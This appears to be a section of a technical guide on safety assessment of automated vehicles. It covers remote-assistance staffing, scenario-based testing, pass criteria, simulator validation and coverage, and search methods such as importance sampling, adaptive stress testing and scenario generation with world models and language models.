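The trouble in San Francisco began outside the fleet, but police blamed a system failure when robotaxis from Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Reuters (2026) reports that at least 100 cars were affected and that the cause was still under investigation the next day. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries.

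One passenger was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which the passenger's calls to the number on the car's screen keep cutting off. As in San Francisco, help was hardest to reach when the most people needed it. Both cases also show why it may be unsafe for a hundred cars to stop at once, even where one car could stop safely.

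### How many agents a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes one minute. The help desk receives 100 requests an hour, which is 100 minutes of work, so 1.7 agents are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car ask once every ten minutes, the desk receives 6,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 100 agents busy.

The desk needs more agents than these averages because requests arrive unevenly. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives the number needed so that no more than about one request in ten has to wait.

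| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour | 100 | 6,000 |
| Agents busy on average | 1.7 | 100 |
| Agents needed | 4 | 115 |

Four agents can answer 240 requests an hour. If the desk still has only four when the power fails, about 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes. If the power cut lasts long enough, the queue will settle at about 960 cars, with an average wait of four hours and only 40 cars driving at any moment.

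The time each answer takes matters as much as the number of agents. Waymo's 70 agents could answer at most 4,200 questions an hour if each took a minute, but 25,200 if each took ten seconds. An assessor should use answer times from confusing scenes, because emergencies produce such scenes.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request remote assistance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the engineering professor Missy Cummings wants regulators to control how operators use remote assistance. A sensible first requirement would be for companies to disclose their request rates.

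### Testing the people, the cars and the network

Assessors should test remote agents with questions whose right answers they already know. Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events, and an assessor can mix similar recordings into a normal shift. If 99% of real questions about school buses have the answer "No", an agent who always presses "No" would score 99% on a random sample of them and miss every bus that is loading. Half of the test recordings should therefore show active signals, some of them partly hidden. The assessor should count wrong permissions to go separately from unnecessary stops, and repeat the test when the agents are busy.

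The next step is to limit what a remote agent's answer can override. An agent can reasonably choose between two clear routes. But a single "No" should not cancel a stop for a probable school bus, and no remote answer should move a car when someone may be underneath it. Engineers can test these limits by sending wrong answers to a simulated car. Waymo says it checks every software release to make sure its cars refuse unsafe paths, but such a check needs to include wrong answers about signals and rules as well as paths that lead into an obstacle.

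The team can load-test the real help desk by simulating the power cut above and sending it all the requests. It should record the longest wait as well as the average, and have someone call the emergency workers' hotline at the busiest moment. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This works only if it happens before the queue forms, so the team should also time how long it takes to get cars off the road. SFMTA wants operators to have emergency plans that match their fleet size, and to practise them with the city.

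*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Operators say their cars can stop safely without a connection, but a drill with one car does not show whether fifty can do so on the same street. The team should disconnect many cars at once, first in simulation and then with a smaller group on a closed site, to check whether they compete for the same parking spaces or block the route a fire engine or recovery crew would need.

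The operator should release new driving software, maps and help desk software in stages. Suppose an update makes a car stop once in 1,000 hours of driving. If all 1,000 cars receive it and each drives ten hours a day, about ten will stop on the first day. If only ten cars receive it, the operator can expect one stop in ten days, and must wait a month for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A staged release therefore limits the damage but takes longer to reveal faults. It is also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only in a power cut, so the operator should repeat the simulated power cut before releasing each new version beyond the first ten cars.

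## Turning hazards into test scenarios

The hazard analysis of the motorway system produced entries such as "no takeover request while the lane ahead is closed". Engineers can't test this entry as it stands because it doesn't specify the car's speed, the sun's position or what the other traffic is doing. They add these details in three stages, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) named functional, logical and concrete scenarios.

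### From a sentence to a run

A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary words: "The car follows a van on a motorway. The van changes lanes and reveals a row of cones closing the car's lane, while a lorry travels in the next lane." Experts from different fields can discuss this version and notice what is missing. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and only this version can run in a simulator or on a track.

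The ranges below are invented for the example.

| Parameter | Layer | Range | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the bend | 1 | 500 m to straight | 1,000 m |
| Distance from the lane to a noise barrier | 2 | 2 to 10 m | 3 m |
| Spacing of the cones | 3 | 5 to 25 m | 10 m |
| Distance from the first roadworks sign to the cones | 3 | 0 to 800 m | 400 m |
| Speed of the car | 4 | 60 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
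| Distance from the car to the cones when the van moves away | 4 | 50 to 250 m | 110 m |
| Speed of the lorry | 4 | 60 to 90 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 5 | 2 to 60 degrees | 5 degrees |
| Rain | 5 | 0 to 20 mm an hour | 0 |
| Age of the car's roadworks data | 6 | 0 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

A logical scenario can include conditions or correlations between parameters, because some values depend on each other. Heavy rain, for example, seldom comes with a bright, low sun. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA)'s *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) takes its parameter ranges from recorded traffic. When another car cuts in, its distance and relative speed are correlated, so JAMA estimates how often each combination occurs and treats those above a chosen frequency as reasonably foreseeable.

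A concrete scenario becomes a test case once the team adds the behaviour it expects from the car and the equipment for the test. The word "concrete" can still mislead. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, a 2025 review of these terms, distinguishes scenarios that fix only attributes, such as the lorry's speed, from those that fix every vehicle's whole path. If the simulated lorry reacts to the car, two runs with identical attributes can end differently, so an assessor should ask which kind of scenario the team has recorded.

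A test scenario also needs a safe starting point. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote formulas that let a computer find dangerous situations in driving logs. Their early formulas also matched recordings in which the vehicles were already in danger at the start, so they added a condition that every scenario must begin safely. A cone test needs the same condition, because no car could pass a run that begins at 130 km/h and 20 metres from the cones.

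### Two checklists for the parameters

The layer numbers in the table come from a model that the German research project PEGASUS developed for motorway scenarios. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined it. Layer 1 is the road with its permanent markings and signs, and layer 2 is what stands beside the road. Layer 3 covers temporary changes to the first two layers, layer 4 everything that moves or could move, layer 5 weather and light, and layer 6 digital information such as the state of an electronic sign.

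The model puts a stationary cone in layer 3 and a cone being blown over by the wind in layer 4, so a team that goes through the layers in turn is more likely to think of the moving cone. By design, the model covers only the physical surroundings and leaves out people's intentions and their views of the road, so going through the layers won't prompt the team to include a driver who has fallen asleep.

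ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) provides a checklist of what can go wrong in the driving task on motorways and similar roads. A perception disturbance hinders the sensors, a traffic disturbance comes from the road layout or other road users, and a vehicle-control disturbance makes the car harder to steer or stop. For a car approaching traffic cones, these could be low sun, a van changing lanes late and a wet road.

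The disturbances are most useful when combined. JAMA treats a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of a very slippery wet road, as the lower limit for normal motorway driving, and expects a car to control its motion while using up to 75% of the available grip. That allows braking at about 2.2 m/s², so a car at 100 km/h needs roughly 175 metres to stop. If glare prevents the car from recognising the cones until it is 150 metres away, it will hit them. It could stop easily from that distance on a dry road, and it could stop on the wet road if it recognised the cones from 200 metres away.

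ISO 34502 doesn't cover misuse or the car's displays and controls, so mode confusion needs separate tests. Its scenario analysis considers the general physical limits of sensors, but leaves the weaknesses of a particular neural network to a separate analysis of the system itself. The scenarios can therefore be reused for different cars, but a team cannot rely on them to expose a fault like the one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's tracking history when it reclassified her.

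### Where scenarios come from

Every source of scenarios has typical omissions.

| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Situations in which people get hurt | Situations that people handle easily but software may not, such as a picture of a pedestrian |
| Recorded driving | Realistic values and frequencies | Rare events, and the reasons for sensor errors |
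| Expert lists | Dangers that have not yet caused a crash | Anything outside the experts' experience |
| Traffic law | The behaviour to expect from the car | People who break the law, and roads that do not meet the design rules |
| Hazard analysis | Weaknesses of a particular design | People and systems missing from the control structure |

Recorded driving can supply complete test runs. *The ConScenD Dataset*, published in 2021, takes concrete scenarios from highD, a collection of German motorway traffic filmed by drones, and fits them to UN Regulation 157. A drone records a van's path well, but its pictures do not show how traffic cones appeared in images from a camera behind the van's windscreen. JAMA similarly objects that public driving data consist mainly of images and paths and often lack the causes of perception errors.

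Road design rules can be a misleading basis for choosing test ranges. JAMA first took a minimum curve radius of 380 metres from Japan's road regulations, but map data for motorways around Tokyo showed many places with a radius below 100 metres. A test range based on the regulations alone would have left out the sharpest bends.

Hazard analysis is the best place to start when looking for new failures, because it is the only one of these sources that begins with the design of the car. Recordings can then supply the ranges of values to test, and traffic law can supply the expected behaviour. Crash records are useful at the end, to check whether the team has forgotten a common kind of accident.

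### Nearly ten million runs, or a few dozen

If the team chooses five values for each of the ten parameters, testing every combination takes

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625 \text{ runs}$$

At one minute per run, this would take almost 19 years on one computer, or a week on a thousand computers. It would take about 280 years on a test track that completed four runs an hour, day and night.

Pairwise coverage takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. It requires each value of a parameter to appear at least once with each value of every other parameter. Two parameters with five values each form 25 pairs of values, and a run can contain only one of them, so the team needs at least 25 runs. With ten such parameters, the total stays small because each run covers one pair of values for each of the 45 pairs of parameters. In that case 25 runs are not quite enough, and in practice a program that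 chooses the runs needs a few dozen.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose the car overlooks the cones only if the sun is low, the cones are far apart and the van moves away late. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, so 40 runs leave out at least 85. To cover every combination of three values, the team would need at least 125 runs, and could still miss a failure that depends on four conditions.

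Other failures occur only between the chosen values. If the team tests speeds of 115 and 130 km/h, it may miss a fault that occurs only around 122 km/h, even if it runs all 9,765,625 combinations. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2023 paper, cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a regular grid left out scenarios more critical than any it contained. If the team runs each combination only once, it can also miss a fault that appears only occasionally.

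As road users are added, even listing the combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 case study, modelled a merging example from ISO 34502 with five cars and four lanes, but could not fully enumerate its variations. A sensible compromise is to use pairwise coverage for all parameters, then test every combination of the few parameters that the hazard analysis links. Testing every combination of sun height, cone spacing and the van's lane change would add at most 125 runs. Automated search can then try values between the chosen ones.

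### What counts as a pass

A team also has to decide what the car must do to pass. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until impact if nobody changes speed. Required braking is the steady deceleration that would just avoid the impact. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and a car at speed *v*,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v}, \qquad a_{\text{required}} = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

Another option is to compare the car with a model of a competent human driver. The driver in JAMA's model takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a situation is dangerous and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². From 100 km/h, this driver needs about 91 metres to stop.

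In the run from the first table, the van moves away when the car is 110 metres from the cones. Suppose the car keeps its speed for 1.5 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and stops 4 metres before the cones.

| Pass rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The car must not enter the closed lane | Stops 4 m before the cones | Pass |
| The car must avoid any collision that the reference driver would avoid | Both avoid it, and the driver stops 19 m before the cones | Pass |
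| TTC must not fall below 2 seconds | Falls to 1.2 seconds | Fail |
| Required braking must not exceed 4 m/s² | Reaches 5.6 m/s² just before the car brakes | Fail |

The low TTC occurs at about 25 km/h, shortly before a controlled stop, so it is less worrying than the high required braking. Braking at 3.5 m/s² would have been enough when the van moved away, but the car's delay turned a moderate stop into a hard one and increased the risk of a collision from behind.

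The verdicts can also be reversed. If the van had moved away only 80 metres before the cones, the reference driver would have hit them at about 46 km/h. JAMA would therefore class the collision as unpreventable and require only that the car keep trying to reduce the harm. The same run would fail under a rule against entering the closed lane.

Using the reference driver that way is too lenient, because the modelled driver reacts only once the danger is acute. A careful human would have seen the roadworks sign and slowed down. From 80 km/h, even JAMA's driver could stop in about 65 metres and avoid the cones. JAMA leaves such anticipation out of its assessment because it considers this an area where manufacturers compete. An assessment meant to protect road workers should include it, for example by starting the test run before the vehicle reaches the sign.

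In other respects, JAMA's driver is a demanding benchmark. The judgement time of 0.4 seconds comes from a simulator experiment in which 20 ordinary drivers took about 0.8 seconds the first time a car cut in and 0.4 seconds the second time, when they were expecting it. The braking figure comes from drivers with safety training, whereas ordinary drivers reached only 0.689 g. It is reasonable to hold software to the better figures, since it should respond as quickly to the first cut-in as to the second.

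ISO also allows teams to set a limit on how often a dangerous behaviour occurs, such as less than once in a given number of hours, instead of judging each run separately. A team should choose its rule before seeing the results and record the other measures as well. Otherwise it could compare the results under each rule and report the most flattering one.

### Simulator, test bench, track or road

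In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's real computer receives artificial sensor signals and controls a simulated car. The test is therefore a middle step between pure simulation and a test track.

| Environment | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How thousands of variations end, including collisions | Effects that the simulator does not model, such as dirt on a particular lens |
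| Hardware in the loop | Delays and overloads in the real computer | Whether real tyres and sensors behave like the simulated ones |
| Test track | How the complete car responds to real cones | Rare weather on demand, or the full variety of traffic |
| Public road | How the car deals with ordinary drivers and unplanned events | How it handles a dangerous situation that nobody could stage safely |

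According to UN News, manufacturers have to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to meet the UN regulation on automated driving. A draft of ISO 21448 does not explain in detail how to combine these methods, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* by ASAM, an industry association that develops testing standards.

The team could run every variation of the closed-lane scenario in simulation and use a test bench to repeat those that put the most load on the computer. It could then run perhaps ten on the track, including the narrowest passes and a few with comfortable clearance. On public roads, a safety driver could collect data on real roadworks to check whether the ranges are wide enough.

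An outside assessor should choose some of the test runs independently. An April 2026 proposal on such confirmatory tests, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors base their choice on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. For instance, if a manufacturer claims that its car handles closures missing from the map, the assessor can put out cones without telling the map supplier.

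### Checking the simulator against the track

Before engineers trust a simulator, they need to compare it with the real car. JAMA describes a procedure for doing this for UN Regulation 157. Engineers first measure the car's performance, such as its braking, and adjust the simulator to match. They then run selected scenarios both on the track and in the simulator, with the other vehicles moving identically. Once the car has stopped or matched the other vehicle's speed, they measure the gap between the two and compare the track and simulator results.

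JAMA requires the gap to be larger on the track than in the simulator. This makes the simulation conservative, so a simulated pass is good evidence for a real one. The values over time must follow similar trends in both, but they do not have to match exactly.

In an invented comparison, the simulated car stops 4.0 metres before the cones, and the real car stops 4.4, 4.9, 5.1, 4.2 and 3.7 metres before them in five track runs. The average of 4.5 metres satisfies the rule, but in one run the real car stopped closer to the cones than the simulated one. An assessor should therefore ask for the result of every run rather than the average. The team could also add a safety margin, so that a simulated stop 20 centimetres before the cones does not count as a pass.

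A conservative simulator can still be inaccurate. If the simulated car stops 1 metre before the cones and the real car stops 15 metres before, the result satisfies the rule on gaps, but engineers could hardly use that simulator to choose between two braking designs. The simulator also receives the positions of the other vehicles, so this comparison cannot show whether the simulated camera responds correctly to glare. JAMA has separate guidelines for checking the camera's response.

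JAMA's certification runs for Regulation 157 use a straight, level road with a friction coefficient of 1.0, and their basic speed range ends at 60 km/h. A simulator that matches the car in these runs could still be inaccurate on a wet bend at 100 km/h. Regulators are still working on the general rules for virtual testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that the points still needing agreement after a workshop in May included uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

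### What "coverage" means

A claim of 95% coverage is meaningless until the team explains what it counted, which could be scenarios on a list, pairs of parameter values, conditions in the operational design domain or crashes in a database. Menzel and colleagues point out that methods for combining parameter values are systematic but do not by themselves provide a meaningful measure of test coverage.

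The March 2026 version of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) programme adds scenarios with cyclists and pedestrians to a table of 58 traffic situations involving other vehicles. The table combines road type, the car's manoeuvre, and the position and behaviour of surrounding vehicles. JAMA compared its vehicle scenarios with three collections of crash data.

| Yardstick | Share covered |
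|---|---|
| Motorway crashes in a German database | 6,787 of 7,567, about 90% |
| Types of motorway crash in a US classification | 6 of 16, about 38% |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle crash scenes derived from Japanese records | 1,004,752 of 1,005,880, or 99.89% |

The Japanese figure is the least informative because a result near 100% was almost inevitable. JAMA excluded pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes from this comparison, and counted scenes as not covered by the table only if they had too little detail. The German comparison is more useful because it shows what the table lacks, including wrong-way drivers, animals and obstacles on the road. JAMA makes a small error there, giving 49 of the 7,567 crashes as 0.006% instead of 0.6%.

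None of the 58 situations is about a row of cones. A manufacturer could test all of them, achieve 100% coverage and still not know whether its car would enter a closed lane. Adding the cones would fix this omission but would not reveal others, because coverage is measured only against the situations already listed. An assessor should ask who wrote the list, which crashes or hazards did not fit it and when somebody last added to it. Estimating how many situations are still missing requires different methods.

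## Searching simulations for failures nobody listed

A few dozen well-chosen runs of the cone scenario leave large gaps between the tested values, and a simulator can explore those gaps automatically. The simplest method is to draw random values for the car's speed, the height of the sun and the other parameters, matching how often each value occurs in real traffic, and count the crashes. This gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate but is extremely slow, because a reasonably good car hardly ever crashes.

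### Why random runs are wasteful

Suppose the motorway system fails in one run in a million, so its failure probability *P* is 10<sup>-6</sup>. Pagano (2005), in *Efficient Rare Event Simulation*, gives the relative error of an estimate from *N* independent runs:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{PN}}, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{1-P}{P\,\delta^2}$$

For a relative error of 10%, *N* is 1/(10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.01), or about 10<sup>8</sup> runs. The team needs to observe roughly 100 failures, and each one takes a million runs on average. At a minute per run, that is 190 years on one computer. Dangerous events are very rare among an enormous number of possible situations, a problem that Liu and Feng (2024) describe in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

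Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for it. If a low sun occurs in 1% of real drives and the team puts it in 50% of the simulated ones, each low-sun run counts for only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a run. In general, the weight of a run *x* is its real probability *p(x)* divided by its probability *q(x)* in the simulation. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the number of all runs:

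$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{failures}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the changed distribution makes the car fail in one run in ten, and every failing run has the same weight, which must then be 10<sup>-6</sup>/0.1 = 10<sup>-5</sup>. A constant weight does not affect the relative error, so the team can use the first formula with 0.1 in place of 10<sup>-6</sup>:

$$N = \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 900$$

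The computer now needs 15 hours instead of 190 years.

This becomes unreliable when the weights vary widely. Suppose half of the real risk comes from glare and half from a van that brakes hard, but the changed distribution produces glare failures in almost one run in ten and van failures in only one run in 10,000. Each van failure then weighs about 1,000 times as much as a glare failure. A batch of 900 runs has a 91% chance of containing no van failure. The team would then estimate half the true risk and calculate an error of only about 10%. Reducing the actual error to 10% would take about 250,000 runs.

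A common check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the batch contains 90 glare failures and one van failure, the effective sample size is equivalent to only about 1.2 equally weighted failures, which is a clear warning. If the batch contains the 90 glare failures but no van failure, the effective sample size is 90, which suggests no problem. The check therefore cannot detect a failure that the sample has missed entirely.

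Long simulations make the problem worse. Botev and Kroese (2008), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting*, warn that importance sampling becomes unreliable when there are many random variables, because the weights degenerate. A run's weight is the product of one factor for each random choice. If each factor can differ by 10% between two runs, after 100 choices one run's weight can be almost 14,000 times the other's.

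### Three goals and three methods

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for a search, one of which is estimating the failure rate. In the formulas, *x* is everything the simulator varies during a run, *f(x)* is the resulting outcome, *S* is the set of safe outcomes, and 𝟙 is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not.

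| Goal | Formula | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | Find $x$ such that $f(x) \notin S$ | Optimisation |
| Find the most likely failure | $\arg\max_x p(x)$ such that $f(x) \notin S$ | Adaptive stress testing |
| Estimate the failure rate | $P = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin S\}]$ | Importance sampling |

An assessor should ask which goal a team pursued, because a search that finds 500 crashes shows that the car can crash but not how often it will.

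Optimisation needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the distance between the stopped car and the cones. If the car stops 4 metres before the cones, the program might lower the sun slightly and try again. If the car then stops 3 metres closer to the cones, the program keeps the change and tries another. The program can get stuck where no small change brings the car closer, even though a very different combination of conditions would cause a crash. Some algorithms therefore occasionally accept a safer run and continue from there.

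### Adaptive stress testing, one step at a time

In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the car's surroundings and scores best by causing a crash with ordinary-looking events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the method's use on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph.

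The state in their experiment is the pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car. An action consists of six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{distance} & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

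where *M* measures how far the action is from what the model expects, which is a pedestrian who walks straight on and a sensor that makes no error.

In each step, the program reads the state and chooses an action, such as a slight turn by the pedestrian towards the car and a small measurement error. The simulator moves the pedestrian, passes the inaccurate measurement to the driving software and moves the car. It then returns whether there was a collision and how unusual the action was. If *M* is 2, the reward is about −1.1. The program repeats this until there is a collision or time runs out, then adjusts how it chooses actions and starts again.

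Koren and colleagues compared a tree search, which branches out from promising sequences of actions, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both methods produced collisions in all three starting arrangements. In two of these, the pedestrian was to blame, so those crashes did not help improve the car. In the third, the car ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb and then reacted too late. This was a real design fault, although the researchers already knew that their simple driving model was unsafe.

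The paper reports that the neural network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that the tree search did, but its own results don't support this in every case. Where the car was at fault, the network needed 800,000 steps, which is 43% of the tree search's 1.85 million. The tree search figure is also the total for 100 separate runs, each of which took 18,500 steps on average to find a collision.

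A less obvious weakness of the reward is that it can lead the program to select the less likely of two crashes. Ten steps with *M* = 1 reduce the reward by 6.9 points in total, while one step with *M* = 10 reduces it by only 2.4. Yet under the normal distribution that the paper uses for pedestrians, the single large deviation is far less likely than the ten mild ones. Corso and colleagues avoid this problem with a version that uses the logarithm of the probability itself.

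Lee also describes a variant that looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. A team could use it to compare two software releases. It might have exposed the fault Cruise introduced in January 2023, if the simulator contained articulated buses.

### From dense reinforcement learning to TeraSim

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, training simulated traffic to make dangerous moves. Almost every moment in traffic is uneventful, and a neural network learns nothing about crashes from such moments, so they removed them from the training data. On a simulated two-lane motorway, these made up 99.78% of all time steps. Most vehicles continued to drive normally, and only selected ones made a dangerous move at selected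 moments, which keeps the importance-sampling weights from multiplying out of control.

With ordinary traffic, a simulated car crashed in about 1.58 out of every 10 million tests of 400 metres each. With the trained traffic, it crashed in 3.21 out of every thousand. Estimating the crash rate in ordinary traffic to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million tests with ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic. About 9,300 tests with the trained traffic would have been enough if all the crashes had equal weight, so uneven weights increased the number needed roughly tenfold, even in this carefully designed study.

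Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks. The other vehicles were simulated and reacted to the car's movements. The estimates reached the 30% target after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Such tests include real steering and brakes without endangering anyone, but they are weak evidence of whether the car can detect real traffic.

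In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built the same method into a simulation platform and tested a newer version of Autoware. In about 6,000 runs, the software had 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers. The software received the true position of every object, so the test covered its decisions but not perception failures.

In the paper's example of an "unknown unsafe event", a vehicle cuts in front of the car, which brakes to a stop. The other vehicle drives away, the car sets off again very hesitantly, and a vehicle hits it from behind. This exposed a plausible weakness in Autoware, since a quicker restart might have prevented the crash. But the researchers had programmed both the cut-in and the rear-end collision as possible events. The search found that they could happen in sequence, connected by the car's hesitation.

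Two papers from 2026 try to make hostile traffic more useful for testing. *SaFeR* restricts a dangerous vehicle to moves that a model of human driving rates as probable. *ScenePilot* looks for crashes that a car could physically avoid but the tested software does not. It criticises methods that discard every situation the current software cannot recover from, because those situations include the failures that engineers most need to fix.

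### World models and language-model agents

In a conventional simulator, engineers program the roads, vehicles and weather. A learned world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes usually develop and generates what the sensors would receive next. If the car steers left, the generated view shifts to match.

Waymo announced such a model on 6 February 2026 (Waymo, 2026; Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and it generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's own actions, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded, or rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall, or request a completely new scene.

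The published scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. They show that the model can produce convincing pictures of rare events, but Waymo did not report any faults they had exposed or publish figures on their accuracy. Ten weeks later, one of its robotaxis drove onto the flooded road in San Antonio. The incident shows that being able to generate a flood is different from finding the speed at which a car wrongly drives into one, but it does not prove that the world model failed, since Waymo may never have used it to test that decision.

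Realism is also hard to check for the most unusual scenes. Waymo took a model trained on ordinary video and trained it further to generate lidar output. If Waymo's cars have never driven near a tornado, it has no real lidar recording to compare with the simulated one. A world model is easier to trust when it makes modest changes to real recordings. The motorway team could take a lane closure filmed at noon, generate the same scene at sunset, and film a real closure at sunset to check whether the camera detects the cones at a similar distance. According to Sun and colleagues, world models produce more unrealistic behaviour as a simulation gets longer. Waymo says a more efficient version of its model keeps long scenes realistic.

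Language models can instead write descriptions of scenarios for an ordinary simulator to run. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) gave language models US crash records of automated vehicles and had them write scenarios for MetaDrive, a driving simulator. With a limit of 20 scenarios, they found failures in the navigation system they tested. Starting from real crashes makes the scenarios relevant, but it draws the search towards kinds of failure that have already happened.

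*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from October 2026, describes a method that needs no crash records and runs on a laptop. One language model writes a layout and a second criticises it. After a revision, a simulator runs the layout 50 times. If the tested system succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or completes too little of its task, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise, it receives short descriptions of recent layouts and must write something different.

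The tested system was a simulated robot, not a car, which had to visit numbered tiles in a round arena without hitting obstacles. Each method produced 512 layouts. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs with two kinds of random layout, and less often with the agents' layouts. This may be partly because the agents usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes broke the rules by using more obstacles, whereas the random methods varied both numbers. A fairer comparison would include random layouts that always use ten obstacles and 20 tiles.

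| Work | What it tested | Simulator | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | A simple driving model | Pedestrian crossing | Late reactions to people at the kerb, a known weakness |
| Feng and colleagues | Driving models and a real car with Autoware | Traffic simulation, also combined with two tracks | Crash rates and types of crash |
| Sun and colleagues | Autoware | TeraSim with CARLA and SUMO | A hesitant restart that invites a rear-end collision |
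| Parashar and Fan | Navigation software | MetaDrive | Failures within 20 scenarios |
| *A Local Agentic AI Framework* | A robot's navigation | Unity | A robot that gets stuck among dense obstacles |
| Waymo | No test result published | Waymo World Model | Plausible scenes, but no reported fault |

All the faults in the table were found in research systems. Finding a fault in a system that crashes every 240 miles is much easier than finding one in a mature robotaxi, so these results do not show how well the same methods would work on a commercial car.

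### How a search goes wrong

A program rewarded for causing crashes will cause them in any way its rules allow. In one crash that Feng and colleagues found, three vehicles cooperate to box in the car being tested. Real drivers hardly ever do this, and changing the car to handle it could make it drive worse in normal traffic. Limiting how the other vehicles can behave helps, but limits that are too strict also exclude the drunk or distracted drivers that the car will meet on real roads.

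Some crashes are impossible to avoid. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision if the van ahead moves away only 40 metres before the cones. Before setting such a crash aside, the team should check whether changing lanes or slowing down at the roadworks sign would have prevented it.

Searches also tend to find the same failure over and over. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that ordinary adaptive stress testing produced unavoidable crashes and repeated failures. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider range of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) likewise criticises searches that settle on a single failure, such as the most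 severe one. The language-model agents have this problem too, as two of their three worst layouts were versions of the same cluster of obstacles around the robot's starting point.

Simulator faults are a particular problem for automated searches. If a fault places one vehicle inside another once in a million runs, random testing will rarely encounter it, but a search that rewards collisions may find it quickly and then reproduce it thousands of times.

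No search can find a failure that its simulator cannot represent. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, so their method could not have found failures caused by glare hiding cones. A search that gives the driving system the exact position of every object cannot find perception failures. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of everything the search could change and compare it with the triggering conditions in the hazard analysis.

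### Sorting the crashes and confirming them on a track

Suppose a search of the cone scenario produces 1,000 crashes. The team first replays each one several times and finds that 150 come from simulator errors. It removes those and another 250 in which the other vehicles moved in ways no real vehicle could. It then sets aside 400 that no car could have avoided, even by slowing down early, leaving 200.

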